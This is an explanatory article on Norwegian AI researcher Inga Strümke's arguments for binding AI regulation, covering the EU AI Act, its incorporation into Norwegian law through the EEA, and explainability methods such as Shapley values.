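# Inga Strümke on AI regulation, the EU AI Act and Norwegian policy

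## Who Inga Strümke is and how EU rules on AI reach Norway

Inga Strümke is a Norwegian physicist and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher, and one of Norway's best-known public voices on AI. She received her doctorate in particle physics from the University of Bergen in 2019, with a thesis on machine learning and physics beyond the Standard Model, the established theory of elementary particles. Much of her research since then has been on explainable AI (XAI), which develops methods for explaining why a system gave a particular output. NTNU's list of her publications, *Inga Strumke*, includes XAI studies of a program for docking ships, of chess models and of models for the early detection of cerebral palsy. Norwegians outside the field know her mainly from her 2023 bestseller, *Maskiner som tenker* ("Machines that think"), and her newspaper columns. She has argued for binding rules on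 AI and for Norway adopting the EU's, and she has sat on expert committees that advised on AI policy.

The kode24 news story *KI-forsker Inga Strümke får Akademikerprisen* (1 October 2026) reports that Strümke, an associate professor at the Norwegian Open AI Lab at NTNU, has won Akademikerprisen. The employee organisation Akademikerne gives the award, which comes with 200,000 kroner and a sculpture, for research, public communication or contributions to academic freedom. The jury argued that society needs free and independent research on AI because the technology is far ahead of its regulation and commercial companies have large resources. Strümke said that most of the research frontier is behind closed doors, so the public mostly learns what the companies choose to tell, or what former employees reveal when they warn of an existential threat.

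The AI regulation Strümke has debated comes largely from the EU, which Norway has not joined. How much of it reaches Norway, and how, depends on a procedure that few Norwegians follow closely.

### What the AI Act contains

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI. Norwegians call it KI-forordningen. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year. Its duties start in stages. It does not cover systems built or used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

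The law's duties increase with the risk. The Norwegian government's memo on the law, which the legal database Europalov reproduces in *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, describes the structure as a pyramid with prohibited uses at the top. These include social scoring and software that exploits the vulnerabilities of particular groups to manipulate them. The law also bars the police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, except under narrow conditions such as the fight against terrorism.

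The AI Act permits high-risk systems under strict duties because they can affect health, safety or fundamental rights. A system can qualify as high-risk either because it is part of a product that EU safety rules already cover, such as a lift or a toy, or because its use is listed in the law's Annex III. The list includes recruitment software and certain systems in education, critical infrastructure and biometric identification. A listed system does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk and does not materially influence decisions, but this exception never applies to systems that profile people.

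Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must

- run a risk management process and train the system on data of high quality,
- document how the system works,
- design it so that people can understand, monitor and override it,
- put it through a conformity assessment and attach the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules,
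- keep monitoring it after the sale and report serious incidents to the authorities.

Systems at the next level down carry only transparency duties. A company that runs a chatbot must tell users they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. Most AI systems carry minimal risk, and the AI Act imposes no specific duties on them beyond a general requirement that organisations have some competence in the AI they use. The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's press release *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025) says this leaves room for innovation in areas such as tools that make work processes more efficient.

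General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, fit the risk pyramid poorly because one model can serve thousands of uses with different risks. The EU therefore gave them their own chapter in the AI Act. Providers must keep technical documentation of training and testing, share information with companies that build products on the model, and comply with copyright rules. Providers of the most capable models, which the law describes as having "systemic risk", must meet further requirements.

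The maximum fine for prohibited uses is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The route through the EEA

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein take part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement. The agreement obliges the three countries to adopt the EU's market rules but gives them no vote on them. Norway could still state its opinion on the AI Act, and it sent the Commission a national position during the public consultation in 2021.

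After the EU adopts a new law, the EU and the EEA countries have to decide whether it belongs in the EEA Agreement. The Commission did not mark its proposal for the AI Act as relevant to the EEA, but the Council did so in its version of December 2022. A Norwegian government working group examined the question in the autumn of 2023 and agreed with the Council.

The EEA Joint Committee formally decides to add the law to the EEA agreement, and the EU and the three EEA countries must agree on that decision. According to the memo on Europalov, the countries have to take over an EU regulation "as such", so nobody can rewrite its articles for Norwegian use. The parties can, however, negotiate adaptation texts, which are short passages in the Joint Committee's decision that adjust the law to countries outside the EU.

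The next step is approval by the Storting, the Norwegian parliament. Under Article 103 of the EEA agreement, a country can make its acceptance of a Joint Committee decision conditional on approval at home. The government intends to use this reservation for the AI Act because the law requires changes to Norwegian legislation and will take money and administrative effort.

An EU regulation applies directly in Germany or Denmark, but in Norway it has no force until a Norwegian act makes it law. For the AI Act, the proposed Norwegian act is KI-loven. *AI laws and regulation in Norway*, an overview by the law firm CMS, notes that Norway's Personal Data Act implements the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, by incorporating it in the same way.

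This procedure limits the scope of Norway's debate about the AI Act. The Storting can refuse its consent, which would be a serious step in a relationship built on common rules, but it cannot amend the list of high-risk systems or reduce the duties on providers. The open questions in Norway are how fast to move, who should supervise, how to use the few choices the Act leaves to each country, and what to do about the parts that the EEA agreement may not cover.

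### The parts that may fall outside

The EEA agreement does not cover police and justice cooperation, border and passport control, or foreign and security policy. In the December 2024 memo on Europalov, the government therefore started from the position that the AI Act's provisions on law enforcement and criminal procedure lie outside the agreement. The government left open whether some of them might still bind Norway through the Schengen cooperation on borders and policing.

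If Norway adopted only the parts of the AI Act that the EEA agreement requires, the Act could protect job applicants when employers use screening software, but not suspects when the police use AI systems. Norwegian privacy and criminal procedure law would still apply to the police, but the Act's specific limits on facial recognition would not apply automatically.

Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority, objected to such a split. It responded to the draft KI-loven on 29 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Norwegian Data Protection Authority submitted consultation statement on proposed Act*. MLex's *Norway’s DPA proposes stronger safeguards in AI Law, ban on biometric recognition* (2025) reports that the authority recommended adopting the whole AI Act, including the parts that EEA rules do not cover, so that citizens' rights get equal protection. It also proposed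 a national ban on remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features. Forbrukerrådet (2025), the Norwegian Consumer Council, also asked for a general ban and was especially concerned about commercial use. It pointed out that Article 5 of the AI Act leaves countries such as Norway room to set stricter rules on this.

General-purpose AI models raise a different difficulty. In the EU, only the Commission can supervise their providers, which it does through the AI Office. Norway is not an EU member, and its government considers that such powers need an adaptation text before the AI Act can enter the EEA agreement. Negotiators have to write that text before the Joint Committee can decide.

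### KI-loven and the authorities behind it

On 26 March 2025 Karianne Tung, then minister of digitalisation and public governance, announced how Norway would enforce the new rules. Nkom, the Norwegian Communications Authority, which already supervised telecommunications, would coordinate supervision and serve as the contact point for the EU. It would share supervision with the authorities responsible for each sector. Norsk akkreditering, the national accreditation body, would carry out the accreditation that the AI Act requires.

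The government also announced KI-Norge ("AI Norway"), an expert unit within the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency. It will advise businesses and public bodies, connect them with researchers, and run a "sandbox" in which companies can develop and test AI systems in a controlled setting. It will not enforce the rules. Tung presented the package as a way to put Norway "on the same starting line as the rest of the EU", with a Norwegian act in force from late summer 2026.

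The ministry sent a draft of KI-loven out for consultation on 30 June 2025, with a deadline of 30 September. In *Norway's new AI Act*, the law firm Simonsen Vogt Wiig stressed to its clients that the duties would apply to every organisation that uses AI, as well as the companies that supply it, wherever the technology came from. The ministry received just under 150 responses.

Several public watchdogs welcomed the draft and asked for more. *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), from the national human rights institution, Norges institusjon for menneskerettigheter, backed incorporating the AI Act and a second proposal in the same consultation, that Norway ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet (2025), the equality and anti-discrimination ombud, called KI-loven great progress that could help uncover discriminatory uses of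 AI, but had reservations about how heavily the law relies on companies regulating and certifying themselves. Forbrukerrådet, the Consumer Council, wanted the government to appoint supervisors quickly and to make the supervisor and the appeals body independent. The ombud's complaint is mostly about the AI Act itself, which Norway cannot rewrite. Norway can decide the matters the Consumer Council raised, within the AI Act's requirements of independence.

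In its letter of instruction to Datatilsynet, *Tildelingsbrev Datatilsynet 2025* (2025), the ministry, Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, planned to put an AI bill before the Storting in the spring of 2026. KI-Norge opened in June 2026, but the law it was meant to accompany was not ready. By August, Tung had moved the target for the bill to the spring of 2027, Estep (2026) reported for NTB in *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter*. Tung said progress depended on negotiations with the EU over adaptations and on the incorporation of the AI Act into the EEA agreement, for which the Storting's information service found no clear date.

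### The Digital Omnibus and the position in December 2026

While Norway was preparing to adopt the AI Act, the EU changed it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments meant to simplify the rules and give companies more time to comply. The EU adopted the amendments on 8 July 2026 and they took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

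The largest change is a postponement of the high-risk duties. According to *AI-omnibus*, a summary by the Danish business confederation Dansk Industri, the aim is to have technical standards and guidance in place before the duties start. Otherwise, companies would have had to show that they met requirements whose technical details were unfinished. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, which covers the Commission's proposal, gives the exact dates, and the final agreement kept the same months.

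| Part of the AI Act | Original start in the EU | Start after the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | 2 February 2025 | Already applied |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Already applied |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026, but December 2026 for watermarking of AI-generated content |
| High-risk uses on the Annex III list, such as recruitment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
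| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Digital Omnibus kept the AI Act's risk-based structure, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS emphasises in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*. It mainly changes deadlines and the division of work between supervisors, but it also adds some obligations, including bans on manipulated AI content.

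The amendments created extra work for Norway, because the ministry had to consult on them before it could finish its bill. They also removed much of the gap that Norway's delay would have opened. Under the original dates, high-risk systems for recruitment or education would have faced strict duties in Sweden and Denmark from August 2026, but not in Norway. Now the duties apply in none of the three countries until December 2027, and a Norwegian act passed during 2027 could still be in time.

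The remaining gap is that AI Act rules already in force in the EU do not yet apply in Norway. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required a company with a chatbot to tell its customers in Denmark that they are talking to a machine, but not its customers in Norway. Norwegian companies must still follow the EU rules for systems meant for use in the EU, as Estep notes, so exporters gain little from the delay. Tung rejected the idea that AI in Norway was unregulated in the meantime and pointed to privacy law, the penal code and copyright law, which apply whatever technology people use. She is right that these laws apply, but they do not replace the AI Act's bans or its requirement that providers of general-purpose models keep documentation.

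Torgeir Micaelsen took over from Tung in September 2026. In *Norge trenger en ny KI-strategi*, a commentary in the Norwegian *Computerworld*, Haraldsen (2026) urged the new minister to begin with an entirely new national AI strategy. Micaelsen has continued the existing policy on the AI Act. Teige (2026) reports in *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway* that the government opened a consultation on 30 October on the Digital Omnibus amendments, which Micaelsen said would give businesses simpler requirements and more opportunity to test new products. The consultation changes no rules by itself. As of December 2026, KI-loven is still a draft, the bill is due in spring 2027 at the earliest, and the AI Act is not yet part of the EEA agreement.

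## Why she wants binding rules, and why Norway should share the EU's

Strümke explained why she wants binding rules on AI in an interview at NTNU in September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force in the EU. She was "not a fan of regulation for regulation's sake", she said in Norwegian SciTech News' *The danger of AI is that it's so good*. The expert committee on AI that she sat on for Høyre, the Norwegian Conservative Party, had made the same reservation in 2023. Her reasons come up at different points in the interview, but they fit together as an argument:

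1. AI is a strong commercial force. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.
2. Services that know their users well can exploit their weaknesses, and people cannot resist them.
3. Consent does not protect people. Almost everyone has clicked the button that lets a service collect their data, and from then on the collection is legal.
4. Society therefore needs binding rules on how companies may use AI.

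The ChatGPT figure does not by itself make a case for rules, because a product can spread quickly without harming anyone. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) provides part of the missing argument. It defines a social dilemma as a situation where society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but people refrain because they would lose too much by doing so. The paper applies this idea to developers at AI companies. Ethical analysis takes time, and sometimes the right decision is not to release a system, while the company gains from speed. A developer who objects may lose the job to someone who does not. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai consider it unrealistic to expect developers to overcome this without support.

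If they are right, good intentions inside companies are not enough. The support could take forms other than legislation, such as whistleblower protection, but binding rules have the advantage of imposing the same cost on every competitor.

Strümke's main example of exploited weaknesses is entertainment. Social media and other services learn what a person likes and serve more of it, until the person has watched TikTok or YouTube for much longer than they meant to. She called this "worse than coercion", which makes more sense as a point about awareness. A good recommendation feels like the person's own wish, so they don't know to object, as they could if they were coerced. As a claim about choice, the phrase sounds exaggerated, since anyone can delete an app, and Strümke herself hardly uses social media apart from Instagram.

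The AI Act covers only part of this problem. Its bans on manipulation apply only where significant harm is likely, so they probably don't protect an ordinary adult who spends too long on YouTube. Strümke expected the new EU rules to make it harder to collect data used to keep people in front of a screen, but the rules on consent come mainly from the GDPR. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Her example is a better argument for regulating digital services in general than for the AI Act.

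### The comparison with traffic rules

The interviewer asked whether it would matter if the rules never came. Strümke replied that people could also ignore traffic rules and drive as fast as they wanted. That would work for a short time, she said, "until something goes horribly wrong".

The comparison with traffic rules works well in one respect, because a driver who speeds saves a few minutes while everyone else on the road bears part of the risk. No careful driver can solve that problem alone, and the AI companies in the 2021 paper are in much the same position. The comparison also suits Strümke because traffic rules exist so that people can use cars, and she told the same interviewer that she could not think of a field where AI would not be useful.

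The comparison with traffic works less well as a guide to which rules to make. The police count crashes, and researchers know a lot about how speed affects the number of deaths, so authorities can set a speed limit from data. The harms Strümke described are harder to measure. They include evenings lost to a feed, and pupils who learn little because AI does almost all the work.

Even without the AI Act, Norway would have rules for AI, since the older laws that Tung pointed to already apply. The road comparison supports having rules, but someone who accepts it could still think Norway's existing laws need only small additions.

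### Persuasion and elections

Strümke is also concerned about influence on elections. In 2024 she was unsure whether AI had brought something completely new to election campaigns, but she noted that influencing one no longer took a large organisation, only enough computers. By October 2026 she had a more developed argument. In her speech of thanks for Akademikerprisen, which Akademikerne's *Inga Strümke* reproduces, she said that democracy has rested on friction, meaning that some actions take time, skill or labour. Persuasion used to need people, and their number was limited. She said research now shows that language models persuade people better than humans do.

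She named no study at that point. Her other example was that many political accounts on X had gone quiet two weeks earlier, when Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centres. If she is right about the cause, this illustrates how few people can now run many accounts, but it doesn't show whether the accounts changed anyone's mind.

Some influence works without changing minds. Strümke said in 2024 that a typical Russian propaganda strategy is to bombard people with conflicting information, not all of it necessarily false, until they get fed up and may become passive.

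The claim about persuasion fits Strümke's argument about friction better than her argument about weaknesses that people cannot resist. A chatbot that argues well and never tires removes an old limit on persuasion, but people can still reject its arguments. A recommendation feed, by contrast, selects what people see without arguing for anything, so the persuasiveness of language models is weak support for her main example from 2024, the time people lose to TikTok.

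The difference also matters for how rules are designed. The AI Act's duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot does not make the chatbot's arguments weaker. It is also unclear whether the law should try to prevent open persuasion, because people who change their minds after hearing good arguments may have no reason to complain.

### Why Norway should join the EU's rules

Strümke gave several reasons for Norway to adopt the AI Act, and they do not all depend on the law being good.

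The political reason is that Norway is part of Europe and needs to keep working closely with the EU on these issues. This argument would apply even if the law were mediocre. Its strength depends on how much Norway would lose by staying outside, which could be a great deal because Norway's access to the single market depends on common rules.

Her consumer argument does depend on what the rules say. She said the rules will ensure that people are safe and can trust the use of AI, and that there should not be AI that exploits people's weaknesses. Norway could in theory write such protection into its own law, but a small country would have difficulty enforcing it against large foreign companies, and those companies would have one more set of rules to follow. Computer Weekly's *EU regulation sharpens fear of Norwegian AI exodus*, from the autumn of 2025, cites a survey by the engineering firm Ramboll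 in which some 70 per cent of Norwegians wanted strict rules. Even the right-wing Progress Party, which campaigned on lower taxes in the 2025 election, supported tough AI rules in its manifesto.

Strümke also argued that the EU tends to set standards that others follow. She showed the interviewer a cable with USB-C, which the EU introduced as the common charging standard despite protests from technology companies. She also cited the GDPR, and believed the same could happen with AI.

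Phone makers find it cheaper to use one socket everywhere than to build a special European model, so a European rule also changes phones in other countries. The GDPR, by contrast, spread partly because other governments wrote similar laws. The AI Act's influence abroad will probably depend more on other governments copying it, because companies can vary software more easily than a socket and offer a different version of an AI service in Europe. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, so other countries will have to wait longer to see how the strictest part of the law works.

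Even if other countries follow the EU, that is not obviously a reason for Norway to share its rules, since Norwegians could buy products that companies had already adapted to them. That would work well for chargers but badly for duties that depend on supervision, because no Norwegian authority could enforce them.

### Would stricter rules drive companies away?

The interviewer also asked what would stop China or the United States from gaining a competitive advantage with more relaxed rules. "Nothing," Strümke answered. She added that it is a myth that only the EU regulates AI. She said the United States already had 58 regulations earlier in 2024, spread across the states.

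Norwegian SciTech News gives no source for the figure of 58 regulations and does not explain what counts as a regulation, so the figure is unconfirmed. Even a confirmed count would be weak evidence of how heavy the burden is, because 58 narrow rules could be a lighter burden than one general law, or a heavier one if every state requires something different.

Her main reply was about values: "We have to choose the type of society we want to live in." This accepts that strict rules may have a cost, and leaves open how large it is. A year later, several prominent Norwegian AI companies had left or were about to leave, and Computer Weekly linked this to fear of EU regulation. The reasons it reports for each company are more mixed:

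| Company | New location | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gelato | Sweden | Norwegian taxes |
| 1X, a robotics company | Silicon Valley | Tax laws that made it difficult to hire the best foreign engineers |
| Cognite, Norway's largest AI company | United States | Faster growth than in Europe's sluggish, regulated market |
| Consigli, which makes AI for construction | United Kingdom | A more innovative business culture than in the Nordic countries |

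Only Cognite gave a reason that involves regulation. Gelato moved to an EU country where the AI Act applies directly, so it can hardly have moved to escape the Act.

Smaller companies provide better evidence for the objection. Ingvild Strand von Krogh of Abelia, a business association for technology companies, said that several early-stage companies were looking towards the UK, which has lighter regulation and better access to capital. An unnamed person with close ties to the industry said a company could benefit from developing its product outside the AI Act and meeting the requirements later, when it can afford to and wants to sell in the EU. The same person called Norway's wealth and exit taxes "monumentally stupid" and thought the slow EEA procedure could have given Norwegian companies up to two years of similar freedom if the government had not been in such a hurry. Norway has since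 ended up with a delay anyway, because KI-loven is still a draft.

The industry's organisations nevertheless support the AI Act. Abelia wants Norwegian law to be as similar to the EU's as possible so that its members can sell in the EU. TEK Norge, which represents computing companies, supports the law in principle but wants regulators to focus more on helping companies comply than on fining them. Bram Timmermans, who researches innovation at the Norwegian School of Economics, doubts that the regulation will make much difference, because few Norwegian companies develop fundamental technology. Most build applied systems for industries such as oil, fish and shipping. Some of these systems may still be subject to strict requirements, for instance if they help to run critical infrastructure, but a system that monitors salmon is unlikely to be.

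The 2025 reports give Strümke's critics reason to worry about start-ups but little evidence that the AI Act has caused an exodus, and taxes explain more of what happened.

Rules and warnings can also do harm if they make companies afraid to use AI at all. Christopher Hof of TEK Norge saw fear of large GDPR fines hold back digitisation. In *Strümke har rett om språkmodellen, men overdriver* ("Strümke is right about the language model, but exaggerates"), Ruud (2026) makes a similar criticism of Strümke herself. Ruud, who heads the company PowerAI, had watched her debate Cognite's founder, John Markus Lervik, at the political festival Arendalsuka in August 2026. Strümke insisted that a system built on a language model remains probabilistic, so the same question can get different answers. Lervik replied that companies can remove this uncertainty by having the model coordinate the work and taking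 the answers from their own controlled data.

Ruud thinks Strümke is right about the model and Lervik is more right about what companies can build. If an employee asks how much a customer owes, the model should only interpret the question and start a search in the accounting system. The balance should stay the same even if the wording of the answer varies. He worries that managers who hear only Strümke's warning will conclude that language models give more or less random answers.

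Ruud's example is convincing for simple lookups, though he admits that a search can find the wrong document and that the model can misread the right one. He recommends reliable data, fixed rules for important actions and a human who makes the final decision when the consequences are serious. The AI Act requires similar safeguards for high-risk systems. Ruud defends the use of AI under controls, which is compatible with Strümke's case for regulation.

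### From protection to steering

Strümke's case in 2024 did not depend on AI threatening human survival. Norwegian SciTech News reported that she was afraid people would lose their spark, and was not worried that killer robots would soon take over the world.

She had entered the debate about doomsday warnings before. The headline of an interview with her in Svenska Dagbladet, *Forskare* (2023), describes Max Tegmark, a physicist known for warning about advanced AI, as brilliant but focused on the wrong thing. In the title of a 2024 piece in the newspaper Dagens Næringsliv, she and Anders Løland ask whether Silicon Valley talks about superintelligence to hide today's AI problems. The September 2024 interview is a better guide to what she thought at the time, because the headline and title show little of her reasoning.

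Others have answered yes to that question. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. Tobacco companies responded to unwelcome science by asking for more research, whereas AI companies, he argues, flood the debate with potential future risks. But a warning that is useful to a company can still be correct. The second International AI Safety Report, guided by 100 experts, found that some specialists consider human extinction plausible while others do not (quoted in The Irish Times, 2026).

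In her October 2026 speech, Strümke said she often tells people that the scary thing is the system the technology works in, not the technology itself. In her view, AI helps concentrate power and capital, and it shapes society in ways that frighten people and that she doubts a majority would have chosen. This continues her 2024 point about commercial force, but it also raises questions outside the AI Act. The Act can require a recruitment tool to meet certain standards, but it does not decide who owns the most powerful models or who earns money from them. Teknologirådet and NIM (2025), Norway's technology board and its human rights institution, also focus on control. Their scenarios for a 2030 with superintelligence differ in whether companies, states, global cooperation or a mix of actors control the technology.

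Strümke then said that Norway influences no part of global AI development, though she added that it might be able to. The government would probably object. State Secretary Marte Ingul led a delegation to Tokyo in March 2026 for a meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, an international forum on AI governance (Ingul, 2026, *Japanese/Norwegian B2B conference on industrial AI*). The government is also preparing a strategy for AI safety, according to Urke (2026), in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* ("Norway wants to contribute to AI control"). OpenAI also chose Norway for a large data centre. Strümke's claim may therefore be a little too strong, but attending meetings and hosting a data centre give Norway little say over which models the leading companies build, and the strategy is not finished.

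She concluded from this that Norway must find another way to make sure that things go well. She said it should steer itself in the direction it wants as well as protect itself. She named no specific measures in the passage, but she connected the task to public debate, the economy, jobs, politics and energy. Adopting the AI Act is mostly protection. That is compatible with steering, but a government that passed KI-loven and did nothing more would have done only part of what she now asks for.

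She also made her most dramatic prediction in the speech. She said that AI is native to the digital world, and that it is probably only a matter of time before humans are no longer masters there. By then she had clearly come to think AI more capable. In July, according to Trong-Johansen (2026), in *Inga Strümke*, she had warned that AI was now better than an ordinary master's student. In the speech she discussed the roughly 700 manuscripts that OpenAI had released on 6 October, which contained solutions to difficult old problems. She said the proofs were unconfirmed and perhaps relied too much on other mathematicians' work, but she still asked what would follow if AI models could find entirely new knowledge.

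Her expectations have changed, but her view has changed only partly. Losing control of the digital world is a much more serious prospect than watching too much TikTok, and in 2024 she did not present it as likely. But she did not predict killer robots or human extinction in that passage, and she still criticizes those who profit from the technology. Commenting on former employees' warnings earlier that month, she complained about secrecy and concluded that independent researchers must provide knowledge "not controlled by those who profit from the technology", as kode24 quotes her.

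She has also become more impatient. In 2024 she already thought that things could "end up going to hell" or turn out really well, and she was never in between. In October 2026 she told the audience that the future is taking shape now, and that she felt there was little room to make mistakes or wait and see.

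## What she asks of transparency and explainability, and what the methods can deliver

A person whose bank uses AI to turn down her loan application may want to know whether AI was involved, how the supplier built and tested the system, or why it gave her a low score. These are separate demands, though people often call all of them transparency. A bank can disclose that it uses AI without understanding the system, and a supplier can document a system thoroughly and still be unable to explain a particular score.

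Strümke's demands have mainly been about documentation. She set them out in an interview with the Norwegian lawyers' magazine Advokatbladet (2023) in May 2023, the month her book came out. She thought it was urgent to require risk analyses and transparency. She called it a "kjempeproblem" (a huge problem) that ChatGPT's source code was closed, because outsiders could not see which mechanisms protected users. In her view, OpenAI's rules for what the chatbot could answer also gave the company a kind of ownership of the range of opinion that could develop. She said that if such rules are secret, there is no room for democratic control or supervision.

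In that interview, she did not ask for labels on AI content or for explanations of individual decisions. Pål Espen Wien, the director of Nkom, called for labels elsewhere in the same issue. The government later chose Nkom to coordinate supervision of AI.

Source code alone would reveal little about how OpenAI protects anyone, because a language model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers adjusted during training. Her description of machine learning in the interview suggests better targets for her demand. A system consists of data, an objective function (the measure that training tries to improve) and a model with adjustable parameters, and she proposed that lawmakers look at each part to see which rules would work where. Her example was an image generator. It draws from a probability distribution, which no law forbids, so anyone who wants to ban it must target the training data.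 But developers have collected data from the internet for so long, she said, that a ban would also affect many things people already accept.

She argued that society would never have allowed Instagram if someone had described in advance how its recommendations work, but that removing it after almost 13 years would seem radical. She feared a similar "custom trap" if lawmakers waited to see where AI was heading. This is a good argument for requiring documentation before a launch, but it is less clear that such a requirement would have kept ChatGPT out of the EU, as she believed. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025 and ChatGPT is still available there, although the final rules differ from the draft she was discussing and OpenAI had time to prepare.

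Strümke called the draft AI Act far too ambitious, but said it had all the elements she wanted. She also wanted a separate supervisor for algorithms, because the data protection authority could only enforce privacy rules. Nkom's new role partly meets this wish, though Nkom is an existing authority with an extra task.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act deals with the three demands in different articles, and the information goes to different people.

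| Demand | Main article | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people about the use of AI | Article 50 | People who talk to a chatbot or see a deepfake |
| Documenting a high-risk system | Article 13 | Organisations that use the system |
| Documenting a general-purpose AI model | Article 53 | Authorities, and companies that build on the model |
| Explaining a single decision | Article 86 | The affected person, on request |

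Article 26 covers the loan applicant's situation. Organisations that use a high-risk system from the Act's list to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people, and credit scoring of individuals is on the list. Article 50 would not help her if she never talked to a chatbot.

Article 53 is the closest match to what Strümke asked for in 2023. It requires companies to document the model's design, what training optimises for and where the data came from, the same three things she listed. She admitted in the interview that she did not know how to force companies to disclose trade secrets. The EU's solution is to let the authorities see the documentation under a duty of confidentiality, while the public gets only a summary of the training content. That makes supervision possible, but it does little for public debate about what a chatbot may answer. Her complaint in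 October 2026 that most of the research frontier is behind closed doors would still apply even if every company fully complied with Article 53.

Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the bank's staff to interpret its output and use it properly. The supplier must describe the system's accuracy and limitations, but information that helps explain the output is required only "where applicable". Article 86 gives the applicant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the applicant considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

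Under the two articles, the bank owes the customer an explanation, but the supplier does not clearly owe the bank a system that can explain each score. The bank might tell her that the score counted heavily and that its own staff also looked at her debts. It is hard to tell from the wording whether the bank must also say what produced the score.

### The Høyre memo and the right to appeal to a human

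Strümke and others demanded individual explanations in the Høyre memo of October 2023. The expert committee argued that larger models are harder to explain, but that people have a right to an explanation even when the system cannot give one. It concluded that public decisions that significantly affect a person must be explainable and verifiable, and that the person must be able to appeal to a human.

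This is a joint position, so it does not show what each member would have written alone. The later report by the party Høyre, *Neste steg for kunstig intelligens* ("The next step for artificial intelligence"), is even weaker evidence of Strümke's views, because it states that its proposals do not necessarily match the opinion of every committee member.

The committee was correct that the right to be given reasons should not depend on the technology an agency uses. Otherwise a public agency could escape its duty to give reasons by buying a more complicated system. Norwegian administrative law already requires agencies to give reasons for individual decisions and lets people appeal them, so the memo is mostly a defence of an existing right.

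An appeal to a human is a different kind of remedy, because it replaces the system's decision without explaining it. Suppose a welfare agency's system rejects an application and nobody can say why. The caseworker who handles the appeal reads the file, applies the law and writes down the reasons for her own decision, but still nobody knows why the system rejected the application.

Having a caseworker reconsider the case on appeal may be good enough for the applicant, since most people would rather have a correct decision than an accurate explanation of a wrong one. But this works only if the caseworker starts afresh. If she sees the system's answer first, she may look for reasons that fit it. The applicant also needs some explanation before the appeal, to judge whether it is worth the trouble and what to contest, and the review doesn't help people who never appeal.

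Appeals are also bad at revealing patterns. Advokatbladet mentions the scandal in the Netherlands, where the tax authorities used self-learning algorithms to look for childcare benefit fraud. Each caseworker sees one family at a time, so detecting that a system unfairly singles out one group takes tests across thousands of cases. The memo's requirement that decisions be verifiable is therefore at least as important as appeals.

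Taken literally, the memo would stop public bodies from letting an unexplainable model make significant decisions. They could still use the model as one source of advice for a caseworker, who might rely on it too much, or they could choose a simpler model. Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, argues for the simpler model and says it often loses little accuracy when the data are well structured. Income, debt and benefit records are structured in this way.

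### How Shapley values explain a score

An agency or a bank that uses a complicated model needs a method for explaining the results. One popular method uses Shapley values. NTNU lists four papers by Strümke and her colleagues from 2020 to 2022 with the term in the title.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the players in a game. In AI, the players are features, the pieces of information a model uses. Features are added one at a time in random order, and each gets credit for how much the prediction changes when it is added. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that a feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

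Take an invented model that estimates the chance that an applicant will repay a loan. It gives 40 per cent with no information about her, 60 per cent with her income, 30 per cent with her debt and 70 per cent with both. There are only two possible orders:

| Order | Credit to income | Credit to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 60 − 40 = +20 | 70 − 60 = +10 |
| Debt first | 70 − 30 = +40 | 30 − 40 = −10 |
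| Average (Shapley value) | +30 | 0 |

Income gets credit for the whole rise from 40 to 70 and debt gets none, even though the debt information changed the estimate in both orders. It raised the estimate by 10 points in one order and lowered it by 10 in the other, so its average effect is zero.

This happens because the two features interact. Income alone adds 20 points and debt alone subtracts 10, so if the effects added up, the estimate would be 50 per cent. It is 70, so the combination adds another 20 points. Perhaps debt looks bad by itself, but together with a good income it suggests someone who is used to making payments. The Shapley method splits those 20 points equally, so income gets 20 + 10 = 30 points and debt gets −10 + 10 = 0.

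With more features, the general formula for feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *d* is the number of features, *v(S)* is the prediction with only the features in the set *S*, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in *S* arrive before *i*. Twenty features have over a million subsets, so programs usually estimate the values instead of calculating them exactly.

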